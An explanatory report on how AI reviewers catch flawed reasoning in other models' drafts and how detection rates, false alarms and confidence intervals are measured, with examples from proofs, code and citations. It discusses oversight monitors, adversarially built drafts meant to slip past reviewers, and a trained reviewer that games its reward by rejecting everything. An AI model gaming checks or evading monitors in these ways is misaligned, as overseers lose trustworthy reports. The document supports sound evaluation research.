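# How well stronger AI models detect flawed or deceptive reasoning in weaker models' drafts, and what the measurements miss

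## What happens when a stronger model reviews a weaker model's draft?

Large language models write proofs, computer programs and research papers faster than people can read them. One common response is to have another model read them. The first model, the drafter, writes a draft that includes its reasoning. The second model, the reviewer, judges whether that reasoning holds. The reviewer is usually more capable and more expensive than the drafter. Its detection rate, the share of flawed drafts it catches, often serves as a measure of how well people can oversee weaker AI systems.

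The shortage of reviewers is clearest in software. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 45% named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. Mathematics has the same shortage on a smaller scale. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts spent more than 500 hours grading 200 model-written solutions to olympiad problems step by step.

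### From task to decision

Everything starts with a task. Suppose a car covers 60 km at 30 km/h and then another 60 km at 60 km/h, and the task is to find its average speed. A drafter writes:

> The car drives the first half of the distance at 30 km/h and the second half at 60 km/h. The average of 30 and 60 is 45. So the average speed is 45 km/h.

The answer is wrong. The first leg takes two hours and the second takes one, so the car covers 120 km in three hours, an average of 40 km/h. The error first appears in the second sentence, which gives the two speeds equal weight although the car spends twice as long at the lower one.

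The reviewer receives the task, the draft and sometimes a reference answer, which is a trusted correct answer (here, 40). When reviewing software, it may also get tools. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, found that a reviewer at OpenAI caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run code than when it read only the changed lines.

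The reviewer then returns a verdict, which can take several forms. A yes or no is enough to flag a draft, meaning to report that it contains an error. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) includes instructions for a proof grader that must return a whole-number score from 0 to 7, a detailed assessment and a list of specific errors. In one of their tests, Pandit and colleagues asked for the number of the first faulty step, or −1 if there was none. Identifying that step is called localisation, and it requires more than flagging the draft. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had already divided the work into separate tasks, training models to answer a question, say whether an answer has a flaw, describe the flaw, and rewrite the answer.

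The last step is to accept, reject or repair the draft. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes how, on the Anthropic team that builds this coding agent, an agent can pick up an issue that a reviewer found and update the code before the code's author gets back. This makes correct flags more valuable, but it also makes mistaken ones more dangerous, because an agent may change code that already worked.

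A second draft will cause more trouble than the car. The task is to simplify 16/64, and the drafter writes:

> Cancel the 6 in the numerator against the 6 in the denominator. This leaves 1/4.

Suppose a draft simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s. The answer is right, as dividing top and bottom by 16 shows, but the reasoning is nonsense, since the same move turns 16/62 (about 0.26) into 1/2. This is a right-answer flawed draft, and a reviewer that only compares answers will pass it. Some graders are told to compare only answers. The grader in *StudyBench* (2026), which marks physics and astronomy problems, is given the reference answer and the instruction "You are not grading the derivation". That is a reasonable way to score answers, but it cannot detect bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

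### Where people use it

Proof grading tests the review of reasoning most directly, because a proof has no short final answer to look up. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on 840 solutions from 14 models. The grader's average score for each model correlated closely with the human average, at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Its grades for individual solutions were less reliable because it sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes marked down correct solutions for being unconventional, so the paper recommends using it alongside human graders. Averages can hide such errors, since a grader that is too lenient on one proof and too harsh on the next may still rank the models correctly. In October 2026, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues wrote in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that checking proofs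 still relied primarily on experts.

AI review is most common in code. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer handled more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting approval) a day from outside the company. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced automated review. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes a larger role for AI reviewers, which now read every change and block it from being merged until their findings are resolved. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The drop is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many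 flaws the reviewers catch, because a change is reverted only when somebody notices a problem. The team also relies on tests and gradual releases, so the drop can't be credited to the AI reviewers alone.

There is less evidence about reviews of research papers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) asked three models to act as reviewers for ICLR, a machine learning conference, and each gave a rating and a confidence level. Conference reviewers judge a paper's aims as well as its reasoning, so a low rating doesn't necessarily mean the model found an error.

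The remaining reason to use a stronger reviewer is to save money, by having a small model do most of the work and a large one check it. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tried this on 181 mathematics problems, with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as drafter and OpenAI's GPT-4o as reviewer. The pair did as well as GPT-4o solving the problems alone, and GPT-4o used 193 tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per problem instead of 483. The saving goes to people who can run the small model cheaply themselves. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and a checker either accepts the answer or passes the task to a more expensive model. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that a checker that accepts nearly everything produces the same savings as a good one without the same quality, so a low bill doesn't show that the checker catches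 errors.

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* describes a setup similar to review, in which the stronger model gives guidance while the cheaper one is still working. The company's mid-sized model Sonnet scored 2.7 percentage points higher on a coding test with the larger Opus as its adviser than it did alone, at 11.9% lower cost per task. But the adviser does not judge a finished draft, so there is no detection rate to report.

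### Why people expect it to work

Much of the optimism about this kind of review assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check. Trębacz and colleagues make a similar argument about code, since writing a correct change can require a broad search, while a few well-chosen checks are usually enough to refute a bad one. Pandit and colleagues found some support for the idea in mathematics, where models were more accurate at judging the steps of their own solutions than at writing them.

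Checking an answer tends to be easier than producing one, but not always. Wei's own counterexamples include adding two 900-digit numbers, which takes about as long to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay, which can take longer than writing it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that coding agents can now generate complicated candidate solutions easily, and that checking them reliably has become the harder problem. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a robust advantage for checking plain facts over generating them, but only when the model's exposure to those facts fell within a certain range.

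A reviewer can reject a draft as soon as it finds one bad step, but it has to be satisfied with every step before approving. So the argument that checking is easy supports a reviewer's objections better than it supports a lack of objections. In practice, people act on the lack of objections, such as when they merge code because nobody objected.

The other reason for optimism is that the reviewer is more capable and can often solve the task itself. On the car problem, it gets 40, finds 45 in the draft, and has good reason to look for the mistake. On 16/64, it gets 1/4, which matches the draft, so comparing answers reveals nothing. Its greater ability then helps only if it reads the line about cancelling the sixes. On a research problem that the reviewer cannot solve, it has no answer to compare with the draft's. How much a stronger reviewer improves measured detection is a separate question,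 and the answer also depends on the drafter.

### The reverse problem

Much of the research is about the opposite situation, called scalable oversight, in which a weaker judge, often a person, has to oversee a stronger model. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes three families of methods for it, all of which exist because the judge cannot just redo the work. In critique, a model points out possible flaws to the judge. In debate, two strong models argue over a solution in front of the judge. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model has to write solutions that a weaker one can check.

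Several of the best-known experiments on flawed reasoning come from this line of research, so their results need to be interpreted with its goals in mind. Saunders and colleagues wanted critiques that would help human judges. Recchia and colleagues tested leading models on flawed solutions partly to find out which did badly, since a model with a low detection rate on a dataset can play the weak judge in later experiments. A much stronger reviewer would not necessarily have the same detection rate or fail for the same reasons. A weak judge may miss the flaw in a physics derivation because it does not know the physics, whereas a strong reviewer that passes the 45 km/h draft almost certainly could have worked out the right answer but didn't.

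Much of current practice fits neither description. OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, and Trębacz and colleagues expect the two to improve in parallel. Claude likewise reviews code that Claude wrote. In these cases the second ground for optimism doesn't apply, so any optimism depends entirely on checking being easier than writing.

### Catches, misses and false alarms

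A draft is either flawed or sound, and the reviewer either flags it or passes it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer flags the draft | Reviewer passes the draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Draft is flawed** | Catch | Miss |
| **Draft is sound** | False alarm | Correct pass |

The detection rate is the share of flawed drafts that the reviewer catches, so it uses only the top row of the table. A reviewer that flagged everything would score 100%, so the bottom row, which covers sound drafts, matters too. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) reports both rows for AI reviewers of 55 wrong and 35 correct software patches. Opus, set to medium reasoning effort, rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches. Haiku, Anthropic's small model, rejected 4 at its high setting, for about 8% of the cost. Across the models, the typical failure was a miss, with the share of wrong patches accepted far higher than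 the share of correct patches rejected. Haiku also returned two malformed, unusable verdicts, which don't fit in the table, and anyone who builds an automatic gate has to decide how to handle such verdicts.

The car draft goes in the top row under either standard, but the placement of the 16/64 draft depends on whether the reviewer is supposed to judge reasoning or answers. Passing it is a miss if the reviewer is judging reasoning and a correct pass if it is judging answers, so the same verdict can lower or raise the reviewer's score.

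A claim that a reviewer catches 90% of flawed drafts is of little use unless the reader knows which drafts were tested. Pandit and colleagues report that one checking model scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first error on an older benchmark but 37.3 on theirs, which has harder problems and drafts from stronger models. OpenAI measured its reviewer's detection rate on bugs that people had already identified, as Trębacz and colleagues note. If the reviewer misses a bug that no person has noticed, such a test doesn't count the miss.

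Recchia and colleagues score separately whether the reviewer labels a solution as flawed and whether the error it names is the one an expert found. A reviewer could correctly reject the car draft but give the wrong reason, such as that the second leg takes two hours. A test that records only verdicts would still count this as a catch.

Studies differ in where their flawed drafts come from. Pandit and colleagues used mistakes that models made while trying to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues used some flaws that experts wrote and others that models produced on instruction. Ospanov and colleagues built a pipeline that generates adversarial proofs through repeated self-critique. The 45 km/h draft could be a small model's unintentional mistake or a correct solution that a researcher altered, and the text might be identical either way. It is unlikely to have come from a drafter that tried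 a hundred wrong derivations and kept the one that the reviewer passed, because its error is too easy to catch.

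## How is a detection rate calculated?

Calculating a detection rate takes a single division. Deciding what counts as a detection is harder, and so is knowing how much the rate would change on another set of drafts.

The four outcomes of a review are enough for the basic formulas:

- Detection rate = catches / (catches + misses)
- False alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes)

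Some researchers report the miss rate instead, which is one minus the detection rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports it for 22 models that monitor other models for misbehaviour. It pairs each of 1,505 bad responses with a good response to the same request, so the miss rate and the false alarm rate come from the same tasks. For most of the monitors, fewer misses came with more false alarms.

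### Why a test needs sound drafts

If a test set has no sound drafts, a reviewer that flags every draft scores 100% on both detection rate and accuracy, and the results don't show that it would flag sound drafts too.

For *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) took 1,525 programs from UOJ-Bench, all of them faulty submissions to a competitive programming site. A model that rejected every program would score 100%, so they built a second test, USACO-Judge, with one correct program for every two faulty ones. Rejecting everything there gives the right verdict two-thirds of the time. Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small open model, was right about 87% of the UOJ-Bench programs when it worked without tools, but only about 65% of the USACO-Judge programs, slightly worse than if it had rejected them all.

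A model can also learn this shortcut. In one training run, Deng and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct verdicts on a set of programs, 85% of which were faulty. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one, and its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. They also penalised a reviewer for accepting faulty programs. On the harder USACO-Judge problems, its false alarm rate rose from 23% to 37%, while the share of its acceptances that were correct rose only from 78% to 81%.

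### How many flags are right?

Suppose a reviewer with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% reads 10,000 drafts, of which 2% are flawed. It catches 180 of the 200 flawed drafts, but it also flags 980 of the 9,800 sound ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore 180 out of 1,160, or about 16%.

The table compares that case with two others. In one, the same reviewer reads drafts, half of which are flawed. In the other, a reviewer flags every draft.

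| Measure | Formula | 2% flawed | 50% flawed | 2% flawed, flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | catches / (catches + misses) | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| False alarm rate | false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes) | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Precision | catches / (catches + false alarms) | 16% | 90% | 2% |
| Balanced accuracy | (detection rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2 | 90% | 90% | 50% |
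| Usual F1 | 2 × catches / (2 × catches + false alarms + misses) | 26% | 90% | 4% |

Precision falls from 90% to 16% although the reviewer is as good as before. Precision measured on a test set where half the drafts are flawed therefore doesn't apply to a workplace where flaws are rare. In the same example, though, only 20 of the 8,840 drafts that the reviewer passes are flawed, about 0.2%, compared with 2% before the review.

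Citation checking has this problem. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models that judge whether a paper's references are real and accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 92% of the bad references and DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 91%, but Sonnet also flagged 16% of the good references and DeepSeek 70%. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 48% of the bad references and 5% of the good ones. If 2% of references were bad, about 16% of Gemini's flags would be right, compared with about 10% of Sonnet's. People using Gemini would check fewer false flags for each real problem found, but they would miss about half of the bad references. A rate of 2% is not unusually low, since an audit of 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, found fabricated references in 53 of them.

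The way undecided cases are counted can also change the detection rate. Kim and colleagues also built a rule-based checker that sometimes gives no verdict. Its detection rate for bad references was 82% when they counted undecided cases as passes and 99% when they excluded those cases, which made up 14% of the references.

### Combining the two rates

A model that flags more drafts tends to catch more flawed ones but also raise more false alarms, so researchers often want one number that covers both. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the detection rate and the share of sound drafts that the model passes. This average does not depend on how many drafts in the test are flawed, and a model that guesses at random or flags every draft scores 50%.

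Their argument is about using a reviewer to compare drafters. Suppose 10% of one model's drafts are flawed and 30% of another's, and a reviewer with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate reads them all. It flags 18% of the first model's drafts and 34% of the second's, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 16. The measured gap equals the true gap times Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate (0.8 here). Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so the reviewer with the highest balanced accuracy preserves the most of the gap.

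That reviewer may not be the best one for other jobs. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which were bad. The first caught 63 of them with 133 false alarms, and the second caught 47 with 69 false alarms. The first judge has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75), while the second has the higher plain accuracy and the higher usual F1 score. The first judge's 16 extra catches came with 64 extra false alarms, which might be acceptable to a team checking the software of a medical device but not to a team whose engineers must investigate every flag.

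When a reviewer gives a score, someone has to choose the cut-off below which a draft is flagged. A proof grader that awards 0 to 7 points could flag every proof below 7 or only those below 4. A higher cut-off catches more flawed proofs but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible cut-off, and AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen flawed draft gets a worse score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. If three flawed proofs get 1, 2 and 5 points and two sound proofs get 4 and 7, the flawed proof scores lower in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

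Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and an AUROC of 1 means that some cut-off separates flawed drafts from sound ones perfectly. Like balanced accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the share of flawed drafts. Its weakness is that it covers cut-offs that nobody would use. A team that can tolerate a false alarm rate of only 1% needs to know the detection rate at that level, which can differ a lot between two reviewers with the same AUROC.

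Research on step-by-step mathematics mostly uses another measure, from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*. It combines two numbers:

- a = the share of flawed drafts in which the reviewer names the earliest wrong step
- b = the share of sound drafts that the reviewer passes

The ProcessBench F1 is the harmonic mean of a and b, 2ab/(a + b). If a is 60% and b is 90%, the F1 is 72%. If a reviewer flags everything, b is zero, so its F1 is also zero. The usual F1, shown in the table above, instead combines precision with the detection rate and ignores correct passes.

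*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) still uses the ProcessBench measure but also reports a and b separately. The separate numbers matter because very different reviewers can have the same F1. A reviewer that finds 50% of the errors and passes 95% of the sound drafts has an F1 of 66%, as does one that finds 95% of the errors and passes 50% of the sound drafts.

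### What counts as a catch?

A test may count a flaw as caught if the reviewer only flags the draft, or it may require the reviewer to name the step where the draft first goes wrong (localisation) or to explain the flaw. Changing the standard can reverse a ranking of reviewers.

Detection rates can differ widely depending on the standard used, as Deng and colleagues' results on programs show. On the harder part of UOJ-Bench, Qwen3.6-35B without tools flagged 88% of the faulty programs, and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 76%. But when the models had to supply an input that made the program fail, Qwen succeeded on 11% of the programs and Opus on 67%. Qwen therefore looks like the better reviewer only if verdicts alone are counted. A failing input is strong evidence of a fault, but Deng and colleagues note that it doesn't prove every claim in the reviewer's written diagnosis.

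A localisation test needs a rule for errors that carry into later steps. Zheng and colleagues ask for the earliest wrong step because later steps are hard to label when a valid calculation starts from a wrong number. Even the earliest step can be disputed. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes how a checker that works through a draft in order may accept the step that introduced an error and reject the later step where it becomes visible. The draft that gives the car's average speed as 45 km/h could easily cause this. The average of 30 and 60 is 45, so a reviewer might accept the second sentence and object only when the third calls it the average speed. A strict localisation test would mark this as a failure, even if the reviewer explained the error perfectly.

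False alarms are also hard to count in long documents, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were unlike any the human reviewers made. A criticism that matches no known error may be a false alarm, or it may identify a real flaw that everyone else missed. Researchers can still measure how many known errors a reviewer found, but they can't calculate a false alarm rate until somebody checks the unmatched criticisms.

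### Who decides whether the review found the error?

A yes-or-no verdict is easy to score automatically, but a written review is harder because somebody has to decide whether a comment like "the timing assumption looks doubtful" refers to the known error. With thousands of reviews, researchers usually give this job to another model, the matcher. It receives a review and a description of a known error, and decides whether the review reports that error.

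Matchers sometimes miss real catches and sometimes credit false ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), OpenAI's model o3 judged whether reviews had spotted contradictions in papers. On 50 reviews where a manual check confirmed the catch, o3 agreed 86.8% of the time. It also sometimes credited a review that disputed a claim without noticing that the paper contradicted itself.

If the size of these mistakes is known, a simple formula corrects for them. Let s be the share of real catches that the matcher credits, f the share of misses that it wrongly credits, and d the reviewer's true detection rate. The observed rate p is then

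p = s × d + f × (1 − d)

and solving for d gives

d = (p − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a reviewer finds 500 of 1,000 known errors, and the matcher counts 87% of real catches and 3% of misses as detections. It counts 435 catches and 15 misses, so the observed detection rate is 45%. The correction gives (0.45 − 0.03)/(0.87 − 0.03) = 0.50, the true rate.

The correction comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and shows that the uncorrected figure is too high when the true rate is below f/(1 − s + f) and too low when the true rate is above that. The matcher's two kinds of error cancel at this threshold, which is about 19% in the example. A reviewer that truly finds 5% of errors would therefore appear to find 7%.

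People have to estimate s and f by labelling examples, which adds uncertainty. In one of Lee and colleagues' cases, with s at 90%, f at 30% and an observed rate of 30%, it takes about 200 labelled examples to get an interval narrower than 10 points, even with unlimited test data. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the matcher must also do better than guessing, meaning that s must be greater than f. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a small difference between s and f makes the correction unstable. For example, with s at 50% and f at 45%, a one-point change in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by 20 points.

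The same formula can estimate how many drafts are flawed from the number that a reviewer flags. In the earlier example, the reviewer flagged 11.6% of 10,000 drafts, and (0.116 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) gives the true rate of 2%. The formula doesn't show which flags are right. It also fails when the reviewer flags nothing, because with p at zero, the estimate can't be above zero, whatever the values of s and f. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes one group of cases in which a model found no defects and people confirmed 23.

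### Testing the matcher with planted findings

*The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) compared ways of reviewing 47 software design documents, each with nine planted defects. Its method for matching reported defects to planted ones was unusually careful. Three models from different families decided which planted defects each review had reported. A defect counted as found if all three agreed at the first screening or if two confirmed the match on a second look.

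Farrag measured how often the matchers missed a real match by having a model from a fourth family write findings that correctly described planted defects, some presented alone and others among unrelated findings. The matchers recognised 3,362 of 3,384, or 99.3%. Farrag also measured how often they reported a false match by asking them about six sham defects per document, which nobody had planted. They reported matches for 26 of 2,256, or 1.2%. Correcting for these error rates only lowers an observed detection rate of 50% to 49.7%. Farrag's own corrections used separate error rates for each type of defect and each way of reviewing.

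These checks are strong evidence that the matchers can recognise a clearly written match, but weaker evidence that they can judge the vague or partly correct findings in real reviews. Farrag notes that the correction assumes the same error rates for both kinds of finding. Independent human labels would test that assumption directly.

The instructions to the matchers also affected one of the conclusions. Farrag rewrote them because matchers using the original version credited too many shams in the first 12 documents. Under the new version, a five-stage review procedure found 7.8 percentage points fewer defects than a single review, after correction. Under the old version, the difference was 3.9 points, and its interval included zero. Two further models judged the 114 real or sham defects on which the two versions disagreed, and they disagreed with each other on 81.

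Longer reviews are also more likely to match something by accident. When Farrag added the earlier stages' reports to the final report of the five-stage procedure, the matchers credited 24 of 282 shams instead of 11. A reviewer that lists every conceivable problem therefore gains some undeserved catches, as does one that flags every draft.

### How the prompt moves the result

A detection rate depends on both the model and its instructions. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, show this with explanations of moral judgments about pictured situations. They made flawed copies of sound chains of reasoning by leaving out a necessary step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail that was not in the picture or the text. They then tried three prompts for the reviewing model. A generic prompt asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The second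 defined the three kinds of flaw, and the third also told the model to check for missing premises.

| Prompt | False alarm rate | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Defines the flaws | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Also targets omissions | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Defining the flaws in the prompt raised the detection of omissions by 48 points with no extra false alarms, so the result from the generic prompt had greatly understated the model's ability. Targeting omissions added another 11 points, but the model then flagged half of the sound chains and became worse at catching the other flaws. Balanced accuracy for omissions rose from 55.5% to 79.5% and then fell to 70%, so choosing a prompt by detection rate alone would favor the last one even though the second was more accurate.

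The best prompt in this experiment defined the flaws that the researchers had planted. In real use, nobody may know which kind of flaw to define. Park and colleagues consider this circular, because the errors that most need catching are the ones that the person writing the prompt has not thought of. The result with definitions is a fair estimate for flaws that people expect, but probably too optimistic for others.

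People also found the generic question hard. In one study, 800 participants flagged 39% of the chains with omissions, 69% of those with contradictions and 66% of those with invented details. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound chains.

Park and colleagues also had the model review 50 chains of each kind, five times per chain. It caught the contradictions every time, but its detection rate for omissions was only 28% if each attempt counts separately and 42% if at least one flag in five attempts is enough. The looser rule also gives the model five chances to wrongly flag each sound chain.

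Alharbi's *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) shows that a detection rate can depend heavily on the prompt. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 55 machine learning papers containing 145 planted errors. They caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the numbers, tables and figures. An error counted as caught only if the review identified both where it was and what was wrong, with quoted evidence. Pixtral-Large also judged whether the reviews, including its own, had caught the errors, but a human who rechecked 63 of its decisions agreed with 92.1% of them. The results don't include how many more false criticisms the instruction produced, so they show that the models could find more errors when told to cross-check, but not that they became better at telling errors from sound work.

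The detection rate also depends on the mix of errors. With an ordinary prompt and no figures, Pixtral-Large caught 36% of the altered numbers that contradicted others in the paper, and Qwen caught 1%. In Farrag's study, a single reviewer given only the document caught 50.4% of all planted defects. That average combines 88.4% of the defects visible in the document, 62.4% of the omitted decisions, and 0.2% of the conflicts with requirements that appeared only in a conversation the reviewer never saw. Excluding the last type, which the reviewer had almost no way to detect, raises the rate to 75%.

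### How certain is the rate?

If a reviewer catches all 60 flawed drafts in a test, its measured miss rate is zero. But a reviewer that misses 5% of flawed drafts has about a 4.6% chance (0.95 to the power of 60) of catching all 60. A perfect result on 60 drafts is therefore compatible with a true miss rate near 5%, which would mean missing about 500 of every 10,000 flawed drafts.

The usual formula for a 95% interval hides this. It adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n the number of drafts. At 100%, this term is zero and the interval has no width at all. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the formula on simulated data and found that it was too confident even with 100 items, where its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For small tests they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which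 runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. For 60 catches out of 60, it goes from 94% to 100%. For 90 out of 100, it goes from 83% to 94%, and for 27 out of 30, from 74% to 97%.

False alarm rates need intervals too, and tests often include few sound drafts. In the test of AI reviewers on software patches described earlier, Opus rejected 2 of 35 correct patches, or 5.7%, with a Wilson interval of 1.6% to 18.6%. If a reviewer catches 90% of flaws and 2% of drafts are flawed, 54% of its flags would be right at the low end of that interval and only 9% at the high end. A few dozen sound drafts are enough to identify a reviewer that rejects nearly everything, but too few to determine whether a reviewer's flags will be worth reading.

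All these formulas treat the drafts as independent, but often they are not. A test may include several drafts for the same question, and a reviewer that misunderstands the question may misjudge all of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that ignoring this grouping can make intervals too narrow. Suppose 100 flawed drafts answer 20 questions, five drafts each, and the reviewer catches all five drafts for 18 questions and none for the other two. The detection rate is 90%, but the test contains only 20 independent results. The Wilson interval for 18 out of 20 runs from 70% to 97%. If all 100 drafts were independent, it would run from 83% to 94%.

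The drafts in a group are rarely all caught or all missed. A common solution is to resample by question. For a test with 20 questions, a computer draws 20 at random, allowing repeats, takes all the drafts for each one, and recalculates the detection rate. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval. With very few questions, the interval can still be too narrow, and Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in the standard formula for grouped data.

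Farrag resampled whole documents 2,000 times and recalculated the matchers' error rates in each round, so the intervals include uncertainty about both the matching and the reviews. Alharbi grouped the results by planted error, since the models reviewed each error many times under different conditions. This accounts for the repeated reviews, but the 145 errors came from only 55 papers, and errors in the same paper may be similarly easy or hard to find.

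## What counts as an error, and when is a draft deceptive?

Before anyone can measure a detection rate, someone has to sort the drafts into flawed and sound ones. Researchers use different rules for this, which give different results even for simple drafts.

### Competing rules for errors

One rule is to label the first false statement as the error. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to 237 model-written solutions to physics questions. They labelled the earliest numbered step that asserts something false about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier steps. A false statement counts even if the drafter later repairs it or never uses it, but an omitted derivation or a plausible, unsupported claim does not. If step 2 contains a wrong height and step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the final number,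 the label goes to step 2. Deciding which mistake made the final answer wrong would take a further judgement, which Yeadon and colleagues considered less reliable.

By contrast, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) count a missing essential step as a flaw in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They made flawed solutions to mathematics problems, all with valid answers. Their methods included deleting an essential step from a sound solution, shuffling the steps, removing a premise from the question, and having a model write a circular argument. The reviewer grades each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counts as a catch.

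These two rules conflict. Consider another draft about the car that drives 60 km at 30 km/h and 60 km at 60 km/h:

> The first leg takes two hours and the second takes one. So the average speed is 40 km/h.

Both sentences are true, but the draft never divides 120 km by three hours. It is sound under the physics rule, but flawed under the mathematics rule if somebody made it by deleting the division from a full solution. A reviewer that objects only to false statements would therefore be right on the physics test and wrong on the mathematics test, and one that objects to every missing step would have the opposite results. Both studies explained their rule to the models, so each test is fair by its own rule. But a difference between the studies' detection rates could come from the rules as well as from the reviewers.

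Other rules fall between these two. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tells the reviewer to flag a gap only if the rest of the proof depends on it and a competent reader could not fill it by standard methods. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a much stricter prompt that tells the grader to pretend not to know much mathematics and to demand a justification for every non-trivial claim. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) has the reviewer sort flaws into critical errors, which break the chain of logic, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete.

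A marking scheme can also determine what counts as an error. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), judges accepted any proof that would earn at least 5 of 7 points. A small, easily fixed miscalculation therefore did not make a proof incorrect, but leaving out algebra-heavy steps did, even if the proof outlined the method. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors by choosing a target mark and then damaging a correct proof until it deserved that mark. Their errors include imprecise notation, which many reviewers would reasonably ignore.

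The table applies five of these rules to two drafts. The first is the draft without the division. The second is a complete, correct solution that includes a false remark it never uses, such as that the whole trip would take five hours at 20 km/h (it would take six). The verdicts are based on the wording of the rules, because none of the researchers graded these drafts.

| Rule | Leaves out the division | Adds an unused false remark |
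|---|---|---|
| First false statement (Yeadon and colleagues) | Sound | Flawed |
| No reasoning flaws, including missing steps (Sun and colleagues) | Flawed | Probably flawed |
| Only gaps that matter and that a reader can't fill (*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*) | Sound | Sound |
| Every non-trivial claim justified (*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, strict prompt) | Probably flawed | Flawed |
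| At least 5 of 7 points (*The Open Proof Corpus*) | Sound | Probably sound |

The choice of rule for what counts as an error can matter a great deal for flawed drafts that reach the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 such drafts. In eight, the error was in a line of reasoning that the drafter abandoned or repaired, and in seven it was in a side claim. A reviewer that ignored errors with no bearing on the conclusion would pass most of these 15 drafts, and each pass would count as a miss. Only two of the 24 had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer.

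Ignoring harmless errors is sensible if the reader only wants to know whether the conclusion follows. Being lenient about gaps is riskier, because a gap may be where a proof fails. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an automatic grader that sometimes mistook a false general claim for a missing justification, and then gave partial credit to proofs whose whole method had failed.

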